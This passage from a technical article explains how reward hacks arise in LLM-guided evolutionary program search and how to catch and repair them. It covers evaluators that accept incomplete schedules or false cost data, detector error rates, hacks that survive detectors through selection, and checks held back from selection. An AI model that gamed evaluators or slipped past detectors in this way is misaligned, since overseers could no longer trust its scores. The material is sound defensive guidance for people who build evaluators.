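The remedy is to compare the current population with an earlier one, which requires the search to save the behaviour of past generations as well as their scores. If 2% of candidates suppressed the error in generation 5 and 95% do in generation 20, the feature stands out again. Every genuine improvement that spread over the same period will also stand out, so the analyser can start with features that began to spread when the best score jumped.

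Earlier generations don't help if the initial program already contained the hack, for example because somebody adapted the program from code with a missing check. The analyser then needs a trusted reference from outside the search, such as a solution that an expert wrote and tested. The reference should be reasonably good, because a naive solution will differ from a well-evolved program in almost every respect.

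Comparing behaviour with a trusted reference is an older idea from reinforcement learning. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt proposed it in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), and Deshpande and colleagues followed them in treating hack detection as a search for anomalies. Pan's team trained agents on faulty rewards while varying model size, training length, the precision of the agents' actions and the noise in their observations. More capable agents often earned more of the faulty reward and less of the true one. In some cases, behaviour changed abruptly once capability passed a threshold, and the true reward fell sharply.

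If such thresholds apply to program search, the comparison is worth repeating when the language model changes. A population that behaved like the reference under a weaker model may stop doing so within a few generations of an upgrade. The last population from before the change can serve as a second reference.

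## From a warning to a repaired evaluator

Counting the items in an output takes almost no time, while re-testing a program in a slower simulator can take hours. An analyser can therefore review the specification before the run, apply quick checks to every candidate, reserve slow ones for candidates that take the lead, and examine the whole run at intervals. Once a check confirms a hack, the designer has to repair both the evaluator and the archive, because the hack's descendants may already fill the archive.

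### Before the run

The designer can begin by listing every condition that a valid output must meet. For each one, they write a small program that violates only that condition and confirm that the evaluator rejects it.

Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, audited the logs of 600 searches and found an evaluator that would have failed this test. The task was to schedule 300 transactions for the highest throughput. The best program scored about five times as high as the comparison method by scheduling only three transactions. A test program that left out one transaction would have shown, before the search began, that the evaluator didn't check whether all of them were scheduled.

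AlphaEvolve's developers built some of this review into its interface. The user describes a problem in ordinary language, and an assistant drafts the problem statement, initial program and evaluation function. Before starting a full search, the user can run the program and evaluator in an isolated test environment and look at the scores and a picture of the result. In the Google DeepMind study by Bäuerle and colleagues, 11 mathematicians used the interface for three months and ran more than 2,300 experiments.

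At this stage, a critique agent also scans the setup for known hack patterns. It is a language model whose prompt lists patterns the AlphaEvolve team encountered during development. The mathematicians said it helped them find flaws in their evaluation functions faster. Bäuerle and colleagues call it effective at catching common hacks in advance, but they don't report how many flaws it found or missed, or how users fared without it.

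Hacks still emerged often once the searches were running. One participant said that often, when they "thought it was doing well, it was cheating". A list of known patterns cannot cover a trick nobody has seen before. The mathematicians often launched a short exploratory run, watched what it produced, and restarted with a modified setup before committing to a run of several days. A short run tests an evaluator well because the search tries thousands of programs the designer would not have thought to write.

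### Every candidate

Google Cloud recommends three tiers of tests for AlphaEvolve evaluators. The first checks whether a program runs and is allowed to run, the second checks whether its output is correct and meets the constraints, and the third measures how well it performs. A program that fails the first tier gets a score such as −10,000, which makes AlphaEvolve ignore it. The evaluator also returns the type of failure and the logs. The search does not use these records, but an analyser can use them later to see which failures are becoming more common.

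In the longer CacheCraft search, only about 12% of the programs passed every stage and entered the archive. *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* estimates that rejecting the rest early cut the computation needed for evaluation by a factor of about eight. One stage required a minimum score on a small part of the benchmark, but a hack easily reaches that score. Filtering by score therefore does not remove hacks, so the evaluator also has to check the output contract.

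The log should also record a number for each condition, such as how many transactions a schedule contains. Oved and colleagues had to re-run programs from two of their five tasks because their logs lacked this information. They recommend storing each candidate's coverage, which is the share of the required work it did.

### New record-holders

Oved and colleagues went through each 200-program search in order and re-ran a program only if its score beat the best score that had already passed the check. This took about six re-runs per search instead of 200.

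A simple calculation shows why so few are necessary. If 200 different scores arrive in random order, the expected number of new records is

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/200,

or about 5.9. For 10,000 scores it is only 9.8. A search that keeps improving sets more records than this, but they are usually still a small share of the candidates. An exception is a run in which a hack has already spread. In one transaction-scheduling search, the 69 highest-scoring distinct programs all used the same exploit, and each would have triggered a re-run. If the analyser had blocked the first one during the search, it would have had far fewer to check.

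The savings matter most for language-model judges. Circle-packing runs by Ishibashi and colleagues used roughly 14,000 to 31,000 more tokens per program when the judge was on. At that rate, judging 10,000 candidates would take 140 to 310 million tokens, while judging 100 record-holders would take at most about 3 million.

Ishibashi and colleagues suggest that this overhead explains why the cheaper model scored lower with the judge on. But judging reduced that model's program count by less than 10%, so with two runs per condition, chance is at least as good an explanation.

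When Oved and colleagues examined the best program from each search, the number of hacks depended heavily on the task.

| Task | What the evaluator accepted | Searches won by such a program |
|---|---|---|
| Transaction scheduling | 3 of 300 transactions scheduled | 3 of 120 |
| Cloudcast | No data sent | 2 of 113 |
| Cloudcast | False transfer price | 2 of 113 |
| Prism | 2% of requests served | 22 of 120 |
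| Circle packing | No invalid outputs found | 0 of 120 |
| Heilbronn triangles | No invalid outputs found | 0 of 120 |

The evaluators for the two mathematical tasks check the output themselves, which probably explains why none of their winners failed.

Cloudcast's simulator calculated the cost of a plan from data about the network connections that the program itself had supplied. When a program supplied the wrong data, the simulator charged it only a fraction of the true cost. Re-running the program gave the same low cost, so it did not expose the error. Oved and colleagues caught these programs by comparing the network in the plan with the one in the task. A resource-intensive check on a record-holder should therefore use information that the candidate did not provide.

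### The whole run

A hack can become a parent without having the top score, so the analyser should also review the run at intervals, ideally just before each migration. It can compare the population with an earlier one and inspect a random sample of ordinary candidates. If 1% of those candidates are hacks, a sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one.

People also need a way to follow the run. AlphaEvolve can produce tens of thousands of programs over several days, many of them thousands of lines long. Its dashboard shows how many programs have run or failed, how the best score has changed, a summary of the approaches tried so far, and a family tree of the programs. For any program, the user can open the mathematical object it produced, a picture of that object, and a short summary of the program's method.

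The mathematicians in Bäuerle and colleagues' study often got their first clues from the score chart, for example when the gains were so small that they could be rounding error. They then relied mostly on the mathematical objects and the pictures, and rarely judged progress by reading code. The summaries were vague but helped them decide which programs to examine more closely.

One participant asked for "the best score that has no violations". Showing that score next to the overall best would make many hacks obvious. In the transaction-scheduling task, the overall best was 21,277, while the best schedule that included every transaction scored about 4,400.

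Bäuerle and colleagues acknowledge that they have limited evidence that their support tools work, and many of the tools were first attempts built on a single prompt. The study had no comparison group, and participants could ask the system's designers for help throughout. The results may not carry over to fields where pictures reveal less than they do in geometry.

### How many warnings are right

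Suppose a detector with 90% recall and a 5% false-positive rate checks 10,000 candidates from a run, and 1% of them are hacks. The detector flags 90 of the 100 hacks and 495 of the 9,900 honest candidates. Only 90 of its 585 flags are correct, a precision of 15%.

The same detector does much better on a group in which hacks are common. Among 100 top scorers, half of them hacks, it flags 45 hacks and on average 2.5 honest programs, a precision of about 95%. In general, if p is the share of hacks, r the recall and f the false-positive rate, the precision is

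pr / (pr + (1 − p)f).

Half is a high share, even among winners. The winners that Oved and colleagues examined give two more realistic values of p.

| Group | Share of hacks | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 candidates | 1% | 15% |
| Winners, transaction scheduling | 2.5% | 32% |
| Winners, Prism | 18% | 80% |
| Top scorers, half of them hacks | 50% | 95% |

These figures assume that the detector makes mistakes equally often in every group. But honest winners may look stranger than ordinary programs and so cause more false alarms. If the false-positive rate among the 100 top scorers were 20% instead of 5%, precision would fall from 95% to 82%.

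Computer security has the same problem, because only a tiny fraction of network activity is an attack. Stefan Axelsson argued in 2000 that a useful intrusion detector needs a low false-alarm rate as well as a high detection rate. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, thinks that people in the field still do not appreciate how low the false-alarm rate has to be. In the example with 1% hacks, that rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.9% for even half of the flags to be correct.

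A second check can also raise precision. If it has the same error rates as the first and its mistakes are independent of the first check's, it also flags 81 of the 90 hacks and about 25 of the 495 honest programs. Precision rises to 77%, but the two checks together miss 19 hacks instead of 10. If the second check always makes the same mistakes as the first, all 585 flags remain and precision stays at 15%. An analyser should therefore treat a flag from a quick, error-prone check as a reason to run a better one, and begin repairs only if the better check confirms the hack.

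### The repair sequence

The first step is to quarantine the hack and its descendants, which means the search must stop using them as parents, copying them to other islands, and showing them to the language model as examples. If the hack may have changed files that the evaluator uses, as GenProg's file-deleting candidate did, the whole run should stop. The analyser should save the archive, prompts and evaluator before anyone changes them.

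Next, the analyser applies the new check along the lineage to find the first affected ancestor. Suppose six successive ancestors in the transaction-scheduling task placed 300, 300, 300, 212, 40 and 3 transactions. The fault began with the fourth, even if the score did not jump until the sixth. The analyser should also apply the check to every stored program, since other lineages may contain copies of the trick.

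The designer then decides whether the rule or the evaluator is at fault. In this example, they would still want the highest throughput for all 300 transactions, so this is an evaluator exploit. They would keep the rule and add the missing check, and the programs that placed all 300 transactions would keep their scores. If the rule itself had to change, every program would need a new score.

The fix should leave some guidance for programs that are nearly valid. Google Cloud advises giving partial credit, so that a program that passes four of five tests scores better than one that passes none. As with the large fixed penalty described earlier, every invalid program should still score below every valid one. For transaction scheduling, the evaluator could return

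(transactions placed / 300) − 1

whenever a schedule is incomplete, and the throughput otherwise. A schedule with 3 transactions would score −0.99 and one with 299 about −0.003, while every complete schedule would score above zero.

In Cloudcast, the fix is to calculate the price from the network in the task, which the candidate cannot change. *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling* (2026) reports reward hacking on one of OpenEvolve's mathematical problems. In response, it adds stricter checks to OpenEvolve's evaluators but keeps the mathematical objectives. In circle packing, for example, the new code lets a circle extend past the edge of the square by at most 10⁻¹⁰.

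They also put the evaluator's code at the bottom of each program, where the language model could read it. The model can then see exactly what counts as valid, but it may also see any loopholes that remain. Showing the code is safer when the check is complete, as with circles in a square, than when the evaluator relies on a few hidden test cases.

Before using the new evaluator, the designer should test it on the confirmed hack, the small invalid programs from the first review, and several legitimate programs. The evaluator should reject the invalid ones and, if the rule has not changed, give the legitimate ones the same scores as before. These tests also help catch accidental damage to the evaluator. One of the mathematicians using AlphaEvolve complained that asking the assistant to update one function sometimes "destroys the rest of the evaluation code".

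The next step is to re-score the archive. If the scheduling hack kept its old score of 21,277, it would still beat every honest program, the best of which scored about 4,400. The CacheCraft researchers restored the missing cut in two of their hacks and scored them again. Storing the evaluator's version number with each score makes it easy to see which scores are out of date.

Re-scoring should also cover programs that the search discarded, because a hack may have displaced legitimate programs from the archive. This requires the full log and a working copy of the software the programs depend on. Oved and colleagues could not re-run seven of the 120 winning Cloudcast programs. If the evaluator saved the outputs or a coverage number, the analyser can apply a missing check without re-running the programs.

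Finally, the search resumes from clean parents. These can be the high scorers that passed the new check, programs from before the first affected ancestor, or descendants of the hack with the exploit removed. Some systems also adjust their own strategy during a run. EvoX, for instance, evolves its rule for selecting parents, so after a hack the designer should restore a version of that rule from before the false scores.

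Sometimes the archive has too few sound programs left to resume the search from. In three of the transaction-scheduling searches, all the leading programs in the archive used the exploit, and Oved and colleagues dropped those searches from their comparison. A designer in that position may do better to restart with the repaired evaluator. Whether resumed or restarted, the search may find a new loophole, as it did with the carbon atoms, so the analyser should check the first few record-holders after a repair especially carefully.

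### When the search selects against the detector

Many searches exclude flagged candidates automatically, as Vesper does, and this affects which hacks survive. In two-way tournaments, the takeover formula implies that a rare top scorer roughly doubles in number each generation. Suppose a detector with 90% recall removes flagged candidates before they breed. If it errs independently on every copy, the number of hacks is multiplied by 2 × 0.1 = 0.2 each generation, and they soon die out.

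But a detector could also have a recall of 90% because it always catches nine of ten equally common kinds of hack and always misses the tenth. The tenth kind then doubles every generation. The table shows both cases, starting from 100 hacks in a large population.

| Generation | Independent mistakes | One kind always missed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 20 | 20 |
| 2 | 4 | 40 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 80 |
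| 4 | 0.16 | 160 |
| 5 | 0.03 | 320 |

After one generation, the two detectors have let the same number of hacks through, so a designer who measured recall only at the start could not tell the detectors apart. From then on, the second detector catches nothing, because the only hacks left are the kind it misses.

Stronger selection requires a detector that catches more of the cheating candidates, even when its mistakes are independent. In tournaments of s candidates, a rare top scorer's copies multiply about s-fold each generation, so the detector has to catch more than 1 − 1/s of them to stop the spread. The threshold is 50% for tournaments of two and 87.5% for tournaments of eight.

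Real detectors are probably closer to the second case, because the copies of a hack have nearly the same code and judges tend to repeat their verdicts.

An Alignment Forum post, *validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, uses an analogy to explain why a test stops working once people have a strong reason to pass it. You can find a French speaker by asking people to translate a phrase. But if you put up a poster offering £1 million to the first person who can say it in French, a passer-by who speaks no French can look it up with ChatGPT and claim the money. In an evolutionary search, selection keeps whichever hacks pass the detector, even if no program intends to fool it.

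Using several detectors helps if they miss different hacks. If two checks each miss one kind of hack in ten, and their misses are independent, only about one kind in a hundred gets past both. A judge and a re-test on fresh inputs are a better pair than two judges because they use different evidence.

The analyser can also draw new test cases, seeds and time steps for each check during a run. A program that passes only under one set of conditions will then eventually fail.

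The designer should also keep at least one check out of selection. *when is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to the French-speaker post, argues that some measures are more useful for training and others are more useful held in reserve, and that what stays out of training determines what people can still measure. In a program search, the analyser can apply the reserved check to a sample of candidates that have passed all the others. If the share that fails rises from 1% to 8% over several generations, a kind of hack that the other checks miss is probably spreading. Once the designer starts using that check to exclude candidates, they need to hold another in reserve.

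A reserved check still has to be accurate. In the French-speaker post's example, only 1% of AI models are aligned, meaning they have the goals their developers intended, and aligned models are twice as likely as the rest to pass a test. A model that passes then has only about a 2% chance of being aligned.

### Excluding candidates or only recording them

Recording a warning without acting on it keeps every legitimate program in the search and creates no selection pressure for hacks that escape the detector. But it also lets a known hack reproduce. In the worst transaction-scheduling search, more than a third of all candidates got their score from the exploit, so a large part of the budget went to variations of a useless program.

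Excluding every flagged candidate stops the hacks that the detector catches, but it can also remove legitimate solutions. A false-positive rate of 5% does little harm when the search has thousands of similar programs. But a new method may exist in only one program, and it is more likely to be wrongly flagged because it is unusual. If the detector always flags that method, the search loses it every time it reappears. Consistent misses are also harmful, because they let the same kind of hack spread each time it appears.

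Lehman and colleagues describe organisms in Avida that used a detail of the reproduction mechanism to copy their entire genome twice. The researchers had neither expected nor intended this, but it was of real biological interest because genomes sometimes duplicate in nature too. A judge that looked for programs exploiting quirks of the system could easily have flagged this honest result, and a strict filter might have removed it.

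In the other example, Richard Lenski and colleagues used Avida to study how complex abilities evolve. A difficult logic function called EQU evolved in about half of the populations, in programs that used 17 to 43 instructions. Some of the lineages that led to EQU included steps that made an organism less fit. An analyser that removed every candidate with an unexplained decline in fitness could have eliminated some of those lineages.

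The response can depend on how certain the warning is. If a candidate breaks a condition that a computer can verify, such as the requirement to place all 300 transactions, it should not become a parent the way an ordinary high scorer would. There is little risk of a false alarm, and partial credit can preserve any useful ideas in its code. If the warning comes from a judge or an unusual pattern of behaviour, the analyser can hold back a record-holder until a person or a different check has examined it. Because records are rare, this would delay only a few candidates.

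A designer who still cannot decide can move the candidate to an island that sends no programs to the others, and keep its code out of the other islands' prompts. The designer can then see from its descendants whether the idea is worth pursuing, while the rest of the search continues without it. The island uses part of the search budget, and the designer can set that share in advance.
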